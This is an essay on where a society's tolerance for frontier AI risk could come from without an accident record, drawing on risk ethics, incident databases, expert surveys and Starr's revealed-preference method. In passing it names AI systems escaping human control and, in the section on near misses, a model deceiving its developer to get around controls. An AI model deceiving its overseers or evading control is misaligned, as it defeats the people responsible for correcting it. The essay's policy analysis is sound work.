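# Where a Society's Tolerance for AI Risk Could Come From When There Is No Accident Record

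## What a risk tolerance is and what an accident record contributes to it

A risk tolerance is the amount of risk a society is prepared to bear for some benefit. Societies have one for flying, for driving and for living near chemical plants, and regulators often turn it into a number that an operator has to stay under. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, has no such agreed number, though governments and developers have said they want limits. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). They had in mind very large harms: biological weapons in the wrong hands, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control. Older industries worked out their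 safety practices by learning from accidents, but no AI catastrophe on that scale has occurred, so a limit for AI has to draw on something else.

### How large a risk is, and how much of it is acceptable

Safety engineers define risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, whereas in everyday speech the word often means only the likelihood. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes the engineers' definition from an international safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, and applies it to AI. By this definition, a one-in-a-hundred chance of a million deaths is a far greater risk than the same chance of a day's power cut.

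Risk tolerance is the amount of risk people are prepared to bear. A risk threshold is an attempt, possibly a poor one, to state that tolerance as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, above which an activity may not go ahead unchanged. Koessler and colleagues offer a template in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

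AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead of risk thresholds, because capabilities are easier to test than risks. A capability threshold is a limit stated in terms of what a model can do, such as help a novice acquire a biological weapon. But Touzet and colleagues point out that capabilities are sources of risk, so a test score is an input to a risk estimate and cannot replace one. The danger from a capability also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are, whether they can access the model, and how well society has prepared. A developer who sets a capability threshold without basing it on a risk threshold therefore doesn't know how much danger it corresponds to.

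These terms address two questions that people often confuse. The first is how large a risk is, which is a question of fact, so an answer can be wrong. The second is how much of that risk is acceptable, which measurement can't settle because it depends on what people value and what they owe one another. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how risk managers handle the two questions in separate stages. They estimate the level of risk in the analysis stage, then compare the estimate with criteria that somebody chose beforehand in the evaluation stage. Touzet and colleagues only estimate the risk and leave the tolerance to policymakers and democratic deliberation.

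In practice, estimates of a risk are easily mixed with judgments about whether it is acceptable. "The risk is only one in ten thousand" gives an estimate, but "only" also implies that the risk is small enough to accept. Two people can agree on the estimate and still disagree about going ahead, because one expects the technology to cure diseases and the other expects it to improve advertising.

Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, doubts that a level of risk can be acceptable by itself. People choose courses of action, and risks come with them. A driver may take on extra risk by overtaking a slow car to save time, yet put off a trip home until well after the bars have closed because waiting is little trouble. When the US Environmental Protection Agency surveyed existing standards, it found no fixed level that was acceptable in all cases. British safety regulators, Fischhoff notes, prefer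 the word "tolerable" for a risk that people accept until a better trade-off turns up. This seems right, and it implies that any tolerance for AI risk is relative to a benefit, the available alternatives and a date, so a number quoted without that context loses part of its meaning.

### The two uses of an accident record

An accident record, the statistics on a technology's past failures and the harm they did, helps with both questions.

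An accident record supports estimates of the risk. *Dark Speculation* (2025) gives the example of liver damage from a drug. Laboratory tests identify a case, doctors enter it in the patient's data, and once there are enough cases, statisticians can infer a rate. The method needs events that people can recognise and count.

The record also shows what level of harm a public has put up with or rebelled against. If people know the toll of an activity and carry on with it, that is some evidence that they find the toll bearable given the benefits. Protests, closures and new laws after an accident are evidence that the harm was more than they will bear. Regulators have reasoned this way. Koessler and colleagues cite British officials who looked at the risks people take by driving, and American nuclear regulators who compared nuclear power with coal, the competing source of electricity. The inference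 is far from secure, since people may carry on because they have no alternative or have never seen the figures, but it is at least based on harm that people have had the chance to react to.

Society has not had an AI catastrophe to learn from, and waiting for one is a bad plan. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that some possible harms are irreversible or global, which would remove the feedback that let other industries improve gradually.

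### What four clean years can show

The absence of a catastrophe might itself count as a record. In the four years since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, general-purpose AI has reached billions of people, and no such catastrophe has occurred. How much reassurance does that provide?

Medical statisticians face the same problem when a small trial ends and no patient has suffered the side effect they feared. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the answer. Put in terms of years, suppose that the probability of a catastrophe is *p* in every year and that the years are independent. The chance of *n* clean years in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the luckier such a run would be. With the customary cut-off of 5 percent for luck, the largest *p* still compatible with the record satisfies

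(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the yearly probability of catastrophe. After four years without one, the bound is 52.7 percent. If the yearly probability were that high, a world would still get through four years unharmed one time in twenty.

For large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*, an approximation that drug-safety specialists call the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and it is very inaccurate for a sample of four.

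| Years without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound on the yearly probability | Rule of three (3/*n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.7% | 75% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |

The last row is for a yearly probability of one in a million, a figure that many regulators use for the risk of death to one person. We would need about three million years without an AI catastrophe to show by this method that its yearly probability is below that figure. That is roughly ten times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

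The 53 percent figure is a bound on what the record can exclude, which is very little, and not an estimate of the risk. If the true yearly probability were 10 percent, four clean years would have a 66 percent chance; at 1 percent the chance would be 96 percent, and at one in a million it would be practically certain. The evidence therefore favours "one in a million" over "one in ten" by a factor of only about 1.5. Carter and Woolson mention a Bayesian alternative, which updates a prior belief with the data, but with four data points the prior largely determines the result. Someone who began by treating every probability from zero to one as equally likely would now expect a yearly risk of one in six, while someone who began almost sure that the risk was tiny would still be almost sure.

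An accident record need not be measured in years. Aviation counts flight-hours and nuclear power counts reactor-years, which a large fleet accumulates quickly. AI systems hold an enormous number of conversations, nearly all of them harmless, and counting these is reasonable for harms that one conversation can cause. It fails for catastrophes, because their risk is not spread across conversations in small, independent portions. Koessler and colleagues expect it to stem largely from a small number of high-stakes decisions to develop or deploy a model. Suppose, then, that we count major releases, and that there have been fifty without a catastrophe. The upper bound on the risk is 5.8 percent per release, which offers little reassurance when there are several releases a year.

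The assumption of a constant probability is a bigger problem. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control, which becomes more likely as capability rises because a more capable AI model is better able to escape control. If that is right, the years without a catastrophe are evidence about the weaker AI models of those years, and the 53 percent bound does not carry over to their successors. The same paper shows that a hazard of 1 percent a month amounts to about 11 percent over a year. By the same formula, it comes to 38 percent over four years, so a world with that hazard would still have a better than 60 percent chance of getting through those four years without a catastrophe.

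### What AI has instead

Many smaller harms from AI have been recorded. The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly news articles, from volunteers. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers clusters of news stories and sorts them with language models. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found 1,460 incidents in the first and 9,218 in the second, along with 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to an incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined these two sources with a third, dropped reports in which no harm had occurred, merged duplicates, and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. The number of reported incidents is also rising. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford AI Index figures of 149 in 2023, 233 in 2024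 and 362 in 2025.

The thousands of entries in AI incident databases are a poor sample of what goes wrong. Mengesha and colleagues describe how harms are filtered out before they reach a database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and pass the record on. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its definition of an incident. A chatbot that shocks an American user and goes viral is easily included, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably never will be. Slow harms are also easily missed. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, notes that growing dependency on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone could report.

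The AI Incident Database also relies on few sources, with 123 named contributors supplying 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match with securities filings, the companies responsible had reported fewer than 2 percent themselves. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) concludes that data of this sort usually reflect reporting behaviour more than occurrence.

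Even a complete count of accidents would not show how often use leads to harm, because it leaves out the total amount of use. Mengesha and colleagues illustrate this with conversations in which Americans bring up suicide or self-harm with a chatbot. In the AI Incident Database, matching incidents rose from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025. The researchers estimated the underlying numbers from OpenAI's published figures, assuming that other chatbots behave like OpenAI's. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations on the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The share that went wrong therefore fell from roughly 60 percent to a third, even as the number grew. The estimates are rough, and the researchers' own model assigns only a 59 percent probability to chatbots having become safer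 per use, but nobody could have guessed at that possibility from the incident count.

Near misses would be more useful here, but the records of them have wide gaps. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that definitions differ. The AI Incident Database includes near misses, whereas the OECD's definition of an incident and the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident require actual harm. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers one telling precursor to harm, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers must report such an event to the state, but the law does not require anyone to publish it. Mature high-risk industries routinely track near misses, but the paper finds no widely adopted system that does so for AI.

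Even if all these gaps were filled, small harms would predict large ones only if both came about in the same way. Frequent small leaks from a valve, for example, can warn that it may one day fail completely. But much of what the AI databases hold is voice-clone fraud, deepfakes and bad advice, and these incidents could stop without changing the odds of an AI-assisted biological attack. Ziosi and colleagues compare this to financial markets, where past performance is no guide to future returns, and note that there are no relevant historical data for loss of control. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that evidence on harms from AI-generated media is now robust, while evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

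Koessler and colleagues sensibly want developers and regulators to collect data on incidents that lie on the path to a catastrophe. These data would improve estimates of the risk, but they would help much less in setting a tolerance for it, because a list of harms and near misses does not include anyone's judgment of whether the benefits justified the risk.

### Accepting a risk without stating it

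Companies keep releasing models even if the tolerance is left open until better evidence arrives. A company that deploys one necessarily accepts some level of risk, as Koessler and colleagues put it. Their example is a 0.01 percent increase in the chance that a malicious actor obtains a biological weapon with the system's help. A company can accept that increase without writing the figure down or even working it out.

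Stelling and colleagues observe that developers who state no risk tolerance set one implicitly through the safeguards they choose. For example, a developer might believe that another month of safety work would cut the chance of a catastrophe from three in ten thousand to one in ten thousand, and release the model without it. That developer has accepted a risk of three in ten thousand and judged that saving the month is worth the extra risk. Stelling and colleagues add that leaving the tolerance implicit makes outside scrutiny difficult. Outsiders have no figure to dispute, and if the next release doubles the risk, they have no earlier commitment to hold the developer to. A government that permits the release also accepts the risk, on behalf of people who may never have heard of the model. Holding the model back is also a choice, and it means forgoing the model's benefits.

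Some level gets chosen either way, so the dispute is over what should inform the choice. Koessler and colleagues find that regulators elsewhere have mostly inferred a tolerance from people's behaviour, copied other industries, or weighed costs against benefits. For AI there are six main candidates. The public's rapid adoption of AI might show that people already accept its risks. Pollsters can ask people directly what odds of disaster they would take. Aviation, nuclear power and other industries have numerical limits that a regulator could borrow. For risks to all of humanity, one can try to calculate a limit from what would be lost. Developers and experts have made statements about acceptable risk, some of them in company safety frameworks. And deliberative panels, groups of lay people usually chosen by lot, can hear evidence and discuss it before giving a judgment. Not every citizen can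 be asked with the same care because, as Fischhoff argued in 1994, an informed judgment about such trade-offs takes intensive interviewing.

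## What would make a source of risk tolerance legitimate

A limit on risk is legitimate if the people exposed to the risk have good reason to accept it as binding, even if they would have chosen a different limit. Voters on the losing side of an election have this kind of reason to obey the laws that follow. If a regulator took its tolerance for AI catastrophe from the odds at roulette, people would have no such reason to accept it. What could give them one depends on why exposing other people to risk needs a justification at all.

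### Why imposing a risk needs a justification

Shrader-Frechette observes in *Risk* (1998) that people largely choose the risks of a fatty diet, while the neighbours of a liquefied gas plant have its risks imposed on them. Hansson makes this difference central in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), arguing that it matters morally whether someone who hopes to earn a fortune risks her own life or somebody else's. He starts from a prima facie right not to have others expose us to risks of damage to our health or property. This right holds unless something overrides it, and the problem is to determine which considerations override it.

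Standard risk analysis avoids this problem by working with totals. The analyst multiplies each possible harm by its probability, adds up the results, and approves the activity if its total benefit is larger than that sum. Hansson applies this method to a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 0.9 probability of dying, or vent the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 0.001 probability of death each. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the gas is vented, so the totals favour sending him in. Hansson argues that a rational manager might still refuse, because sending him in would be unfair to him.

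People usually defend totals by arguing that they save the most lives in the long run. That works for seat belts, since there are enough road accidents for good and bad luck to cancel out. But Hansson notes that some events, such as a nuclear war, are too large for anything else to offset. An AI catastrophe would also be too large to offset.

The right against risk cannot be absolute either, or nobody could drive through a town. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two ways of loosening it, which are to count a risk as a violation only above some threshold, or to permit the risk but require compensation. The paper finds serious practical problems with both and considers the paralysis objection probably fatal unless somebody can justify a particular threshold. For AI, this makes the argument circular, because an acceptable threshold is what society is trying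 to find. Compensation cannot help if a disaster kills the people who are owed it.

### Four justifications and one hard case

Philosophers have offered four main justifications for imposing a risk on people: they have actually consented, they would consent under fair conditions, the risks and benefits are fairly shared, or a democratic process has authorised the risk. To compare them, suppose a company's release of a new model adds one in ten thousand to the chance of an engineered pandemic that would kill 100 million people, which amounts to 10,000 expected deaths. Someone who has never used a chatbot is about as exposed as someone who uses one all day. The exposed include a five-year-old, a farmer in Malawi who has no vote in the company's home country, and, if copies of the model stay in circulation, people born in 2100.

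In *Risk and Consent*, MacLean (1982) thinks consent is the most promising way to justify centralised decisions that impose risks, ahead of justice, rights or efficiency. The appeal to consent has also reached regulators. *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, a report on industrial hazards, includes the principle that other people's activities should not significantly increase our everyday risks without our personal consent.

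But MacLean concedes that nobody can obtain actual consent from large numbers of people, and Hansson argues that insisting on it would produce "a society of stalemates", in which every resident of a town could veto everyone else's driving and every driver could veto the neighbours' coal fires. Fischhoff adds that people would use their vetoes strategically. If a technology cannot go ahead without my agreement, I should hold out for much more compensation than I would normally think adequate, and the better informed I am, the more I can demand.

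In the pandemic case, one refusal among eight billion people would stop the release. The child is too young to consent, and nobody can ask the people of 2100. The farmer could answer, but nobody has asked him. Munthe (1997) makes the same complaint about the countries around the Baltic, and argues that Swedes and Danes are entitled to choose a risk for themselves, but that the citizens of the other Baltic states have an extra risk forced on them. Requiring actual consent would protect all these people, but only by forbidding almost everything anyone does.

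Hypothetical consent is meant to keep the appeal of consent without giving each person a veto. MacLean considers what a reasonable person would agree to and describes three models of consent. The more a model can justify, the more controversial it is. Fischhoff similarly proposes judging a technology by the values people would express if they could neither exploit a veto nor be exploited, and he would exclude people whose attitudes to risk are extreme. One advantage of hypothetical consent is that we can imagine asking anyone, including the farmer, the child and the people of 2100.

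It is much harder to say what they would agree to. Hansson recalls the debate over John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, which imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. Philosophers could not agree on how such people would handle uncertainty. In the pandemic case, someone who looks only at the worst possible outcome would reject a risk of one in ten thousand, or even one in ten billion. Someone who maximises expected lives would accept the release as soon as the model saved more than 10,000 people. The same thought experiment therefore produces a tolerance of zero or a rather generous one, depending on the decision rule the philosopher gives the imagined people. If they all agree because they all have the same rule, Hansson observes, the result comes from the rule and their agreement adds nothing.

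Another difficulty is how much weight to give future people. Economists often discount later costs by a fixed percentage a year, and Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk assessment*, notes that doing so begs the question of what rights future generations have. At 3 percent a year, a death a century from now counts for about a nineteenth of a death today, and a death in 500 years for less than a two-millionth. The choice of discount rate can therefore change a risk limit by orders of magnitude. The future people affected can't contest that choice, and if the catastrophe ended humanity, they would never exist. Philosophers dispute whether someone who never comes to exist can have been wronged.

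Hansson's own solution depends on what each exposed person gains, and he reaches it by correcting simpler rules. A rule that allows any risk outweighed by its benefits would permit the pandemic risk if the model saved 20,000 lives, even if all of them were in rich countries. Requiring that the benefit to each exposed person outweigh her own risk would prevent this, but it would also stop most traffic, since strangers' driving is of no use to her. We can fix that by letting people exchange risks, so that others may endanger me by driving if I may do the same to them.

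This still leaves out exchanges of unlike risks. I may live beside a factory whose product I never use, while someone else lives beside the factory that makes what I buy. Hansson therefore widens the rule to allow exposing a person to a risk if the exposure is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The wider rule would still permit a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society. In the final version, the system must also be equitable, so that everyone exposed receives a fair share of the advantages.

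By this standard the child may do fairly well, because she will probably live with the benefits of AI for longer than the adults who decided. The farmer does badly, because he bears roughly the same risk as a shareholder in California but will likely get far less of the benefit, and he imposes no comparable risk in return. People in 2100 may inherit cures as well as dangers, but they can't take part in an exchange with us.

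*Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes a stricter rule, that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that no one could realistically repair. This fits the intuition that extinction differs from a very bad accident. But without a lower limit on probability, the rule could prohibit much ordinary biological research as well as frontier AI. A regulator concerned with fair distribution can check who gains, who is exposed, and whether the losses could be made good, but these checks don't set an acceptable level of risk, and people will disagree about what is equitable.

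Democracies settle such disagreements by procedure. MacLean (1986), in *Consent and the Justification of Risk Analysis*, starts from the principle that a democratic government draws its legitimacy from the consent of the governed, but adds that it is hard to say what counts as consent when opinions are divided. A workable reading is that citizens accept a way of deciding and keep the power to replace those who decide, which does not require unanimity. Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds. Fischhoff warns that people care as much about how such decisions are made as about what is decided, so analysis can inform a political process but cannot replace it.

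Democratic authorisation works tolerably well for the child. She has no vote, but her parents do, and regulators can write special protection into a limit. Koessler and colleagues mention that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter thresholds where they endanger schools and hospitals. The farmer is again the harder case. A state that licenses a chemical plant usually governs most of the people an explosion could harm, whereas a state that licenses a frontier AI model governs a small fraction of those exposed. That state's limit can bind the company, and the farmer may well prefer it to no limit, but it cannot count as his acceptance of the risk. An international agreement would come closer, to the extent that his government represents him. The people of 2100 have no representative unless a law appoints one.

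Some evidence suggests that even citizens of the leading AI country would not want it to decide alone. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults. On a ten-point scale, 78 percent rated the importance of overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher. Asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". More than half of those who chose a substantive option picked either a multinational or a public-private partnership. The researchers treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, though some people may have meant it literally. The question was also about running AI systems, and someone might trust a partnership to do that but still want Congress to set the limit on risk.

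### Five tests

None of the four justifications works alone for a risk as wide as this one, but each identifies a defect that would give exposed people grounds to reject a limit. Together they suggest five tests for any proposed source of a risk tolerance:

1. Relevance: the source measures acceptance of this risk and not of something else.
2. Understanding: the people consulted understood the risk.
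3. Inclusion: the people consulted include those exposed, or someone who speaks for them.
4. Independence: those who profit from the activity do not control the answer.
5. Authorisation: someone accountable has authorised the use of the source.

Relevance and understanding come from the idea of consent, since agreeing to one thing is not agreeing to another, and agreement without information is worth little. Fischhoff's example is a factory whose emissions may give a person who lives at its boundary for 70 years at most a one-in-a-million chance of death. A middle-aged worker may live there because the housing is cheap and the commute is short. A child may live there because her parents could not afford to move when the factory arrived. An official could not conclude from the number of residents that the neighbourhood accepts the emissions, because that number partly reflects house prices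 and the child never chose to live there.

People need more than a probability to understand a risk. Hansson points out that experts have been wrong before, and that for a layperson the chance that they are wrong again may be the largest part of the risk. Someone who hears "one in ten thousand" therefore needs to know whether the figure rests on long experience or on a guess. Fischhoff doubts that ordinary survey interviews, which record fragmentary opinions as though they were settled values, can produce this understanding. He would question fewer people and give them time to think, much as courts do with juries. On this test, a panel of citizens who deliberate should do better than a poll about acceptable odds.

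Every source of risk tolerance would fail a strict test of inclusion, because nobody can consult the unborn. A fairer test is whether anyone was responsible for representing them and whether that affected the risk limit.

A source of risk tolerance that lacks official authority can gain it later. A parliament can authorise a limit that began as an engineer's guess, after a debate that includes people other than engineers. It can also adopt the result of a good survey that had no official standing when researchers carried it out. But a vote cannot fix a survey whose respondents did not understand the question. A limit can also be legally binding without being evidence of what the public accepts, so officials who defend it should say whether they are claiming legal authority or public acceptance.

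### Authorities or industry

Current practice most plainly fails the test of independence, because AI developers mostly set their own limits. Stelling and colleagues assessed one developer's safety framework and found no evidence that the company had asked the public what levels of risk it finds acceptable, or had sought a regulator's view. They gave the company's process for defining a risk tolerance a score of zero percent. Ziosi and colleagues list how to set acceptance criteria among the field's open problems, and public input is still only a proposal.

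An older dispute about oil drilling concerns who should set the criteria for acceptable risk. Norwegian petroleum regulations require each operator to set its own criteria for major accidents and environmental damage, and to take further safety measures if it does not meet them. This follows from the principle of internal control, which makes the operator fully responsible for identifying and controlling hazards. In *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) examine the practice using expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under uncertainty. They conclude that if there are to be such criteria, the authorities should set them, as they do in Britain, because criteria written by industry would not in general serve society's interest.

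A safety measure can be worth much less to a company's owners than to society. Suppose that a measure costs $50 million and removes a 1 percent chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage. Society should want the measure, which is worth $100 million to it. But a company worth $1 billion cannot lose more than that, so the measure is worth at most $10 million to its owners, and a criterion that serves them will not require it. This can happen even if everyone in the company is careful and honest. The gap grows with the size of the accident, and in a catastrophe that kills millions, nearly all the loss falls on people outside the company. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, likewise distinguishes the public, which is most vulnerable, from the developers and governance bodies that bear primary responsibility.

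One objection is that regulators know too little. A developer has tested its model for months and employs the people who understand it, while the regulator may have a handful of staff and a summary. This is a good reason for companies to supply information about the size of a risk, but it doesn't show that they should decide how much of it other people must bear. Still, a regulator who can't check a company's estimate can't tell whether the company has met the limit, and one who misjudges what people would give up for more safety may forbid something valuable for very little gain.

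Regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the agency that oversees it, is a more serious worry. A captured regulator would adopt roughly the limit the companies wanted and give it the appearance of public authority, which may be worse than an openly commercial limit that people know to distrust. Still, legislators can replace a regulator's leadership and courts can demand its reasons, while outsiders have few such powers over a company's internal policy. The argument for having authorities set the limit therefore still holds, provided they have their own technical staff and people without a stake in the industry help set it.

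### What experts prefer, and what their preference is worth

Experts on AI policy lean the same way. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 people to take part in the autumn of 2024, and 166 did. They invited 268 members of an expert network that advises the OECD, an intergovernmental group of mostly wealthy countries, and 111 AI researchers from outside the network. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). All questions were optional, and about 125 to 130 people answered those shown here.

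| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| **Basis for risk thresholds** | |
| Expert opinions | 0.63 |
| Thresholds from other safety-critical industries | 0.61 |
| Cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| Revealed preferences in everyday activities | −0.02 |
| **Who should set thresholds** | |
| Stakeholder panels | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
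| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| **Who should provide input** | |
| Academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
| Civil society organisations | 1.28 |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 1.19 |
| AI companies | 1.12 |
| People most affected by the risks | 1.04 |
| The public | 0.66 |

The experts' answers were clearer on who should decide than on what basis. They favoured stakeholder panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people, which differ from panels of citizens chosen by lot. Support for using expert opinion, other industries or cost-benefit analysis as a basis fell between indifference and mild agreement, and with about 130 answers the differences among the three are not meaningful. Only revealed preferences, the risks that people seem to accept in activities such as driving, scored differently, with the experts neutral about them. The experts also agreed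 more strongly that thresholds from other industries may not apply to AI (0.82) than that they should be used.

The 0.63 figure does not justify letting experts set the limit. Specialists' agreement about how a virus spreads is evidence because they have studied the question and could have found otherwise. They have not studied in that way how much risk a farmer in Malawi should bear for better software. Fischhoff argues that professionals cannot stand in for the public, partly because they could too easily report what they would want in the public's place, or what they would like the public to want. In this survey, the experts rated academic input more than twice as highly as public input. Some of them worried that laypeople lack the technical knowledge to contribute. That concern is fair when the task is estimating a risk, but weaker when it is deciding whether to accept one.

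The sample also falls short on inclusion and authorisation. Among participants who gave their country, 61 percent lived in the United States, Britain or France. Nobody elected them, and fewer than half of those invited took part. Schuett and colleagues describe the results as suggestive rather than authoritative. Their public consultation on the OECD's website drew only 45 participants, at least three of whom had also answered the expert survey.

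The experts also had interests at stake, and they acknowledged the risk. Of the 98 statements, they gave the second-highest rating, 1.54, to the one saying that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds. About a fifth of participants worked in the private sector, and they averaged 0.5 on whether a company that exceeds a capability threshold should notify an independent public body, compared with 1.33 for everyone else.

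## Whether rapid adoption of AI shows that the public accepts its risks

People have adopted AI faster than most earlier technologies despite constant warnings about it, which suggests that the public accepts its risks. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed were neutral about relying on such revealed preferences, but the approach has a serious history in the study of risk and uses evidence that already exists.

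### How Starr read a tolerance from statistics

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, the dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, published *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* in *Science*. He wanted to find the balance American society had already struck between risk and benefit, hoping it would help with decisions about new technologies. He assumed that national accident records reveal consistent patterns in the deaths that technologies cause, and that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to support predictions.

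Starr measured the risk of each activity as deaths per hour of exposure, which makes a short flight comparable with a lifetime of using electricity. He also put a dollar value on its benefit. For activities that people choose, he used what the average participant spends on them, and for those that society more or less imposes, he used what they add to the average person's income. He valued electric power, for example, at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how far national output would fall without it. He then plotted risk against benefit and looked for a pattern.

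Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote the three findings that made the paper famous:

- People seem willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.
- The risk of death from disease seems to serve as a psychological yardstick for other risks.
- The risk that people accept seems to grow with the third power of the benefit, so that an activity with twice the benefit may be eight times as dangerous.

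Starr based his idea of using the risk of death from disease as a yardstick partly on the risk of driving. About 1 percent of a population dies in a typical year, mostly of disease, or roughly one death per million hours lived. Starr found that driving had become safer as more people took it up, and that its risk had levelled off slightly below the risk from disease. Because nearly everyone travelled by car by then, he thought this level probably represented "a true societal judgment" about how much risk the benefits were worth.

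### The same data with other results

Starr added caveats, but others began to treat his formulas almost as laws of behaviour. This worried Otway and Cohen, who repeated the analysis with Starr's data.

Otway and Cohen started with miners, whose accident rates had seemed to rise with the third power of their wages. But a miner's wage mostly pays for ordinary work, and manuals on pay attributed at most 10 percent of an industrial wage to danger. Otway and Cohen therefore subtracted $2.00 an hour, the average pay for basic services in coal mining in 1967, and compared the remainder with the risk. The relationship became roughly linear instead of cubic. They also cite an earlier check that added other kinds of mining and more states, and found no good reason to infer any general relationship.

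They then fitted curves to the other activities. For voluntary risks, the best fit was a power of 1.8. The involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. Without it, the other three points gave roughly a sixth power.

| Data | Power of the benefit | Risk accepted if the benefit doubles |
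|---|---|---|
| Starr's general finding | 3 | 8 times as high |
| Miners, counting only pay above $2.00 an hour | about 1 | about twice as high |
| Voluntary activities | 1.8 | 3.5 times as high |
| Involuntary activities, without natural hazards | about 6 | about 64 times as high |

The fitted curves for voluntary and involuntary risks also cross, so no single ratio separates them. Otway and Cohen still think personal control affects which risks people accept, but they call any numerical ratio drawn from these data speculative.

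The benefit estimates were no more reliable than the curves. Otway and Cohen valued electricity by the output of the utility industry and got about $100 per person, a tenth of Starr's figure, though they don't claim that either is correct. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, a tenfold disagreement about the benefit becomes a thousandfold disagreement about the acceptable risk, as large as the gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary risks.

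Otway and Cohen point out that while participation in car travel rose about sevenfold, Americans' disposable income also rose, by about fourfold after inflation. People may have bought cars because they could now afford them, whatever they thought of the death rate. Otway and Cohen conclude that the method is too sensitive to assumptions and to how the data are handled. They are equally critical of their own curves, which they fitted only to test Starr's, because so few data points could not justify them.

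A more basic obstacle to applying Starr's method to AI is that its first step requires an accident record. Without data on deaths per hour of exposure to AI catastrophe, AI can't be plotted on his graph. His distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks would not help an enthusiast either. Nobody can opt out of an engineered pandemic, so it is an involuntary risk, a kind Starr thought people tolerate far less.

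### The argument from adoption

A looser version of the argument relies on the scale of use instead of the graph. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, from September 2026, reported 1.2 billion weekly users. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, from November 2026, reported that 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16 percent daily. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that 49 percent of American adults used chatbots, compared with 33 percent in 2024, though the wording of the question had changed.

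Someone who sees acceptance in these figures could reason much as Starr did about cars. On this view, people's use of AI is better evidence of what they accept than their survey answers, because using AI takes time, some trust and sometimes money, while telling a pollster that AI may end the world takes almost no effort. People have heard scientists and company executives warn about AI for years, and more of them use it every year. Society worked out how much danger it would accept from cars and electricity by living with them, without a referendum, and regulators started from there. If officials now set a limit far stricter than people's conduct suggests, they would be putting the survey answers of a few thousand people ahead of the choices of a billion adults.

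This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who relies on polls, but the idea that behaviour is more reliable than survey answers has less support than it seems to. *How people know their risk preference* describes recent findings that survey answers about risk are more stable than choices in laboratory lotteries and better predict the risks people take in real life. In the study, more than 3,000 people explained such answers, and they tended to recall things they had done voluntarily and with real consequences. So behaviour is evidence of a person's attitude to risk, provided that the person chose it and it had consequences for her.

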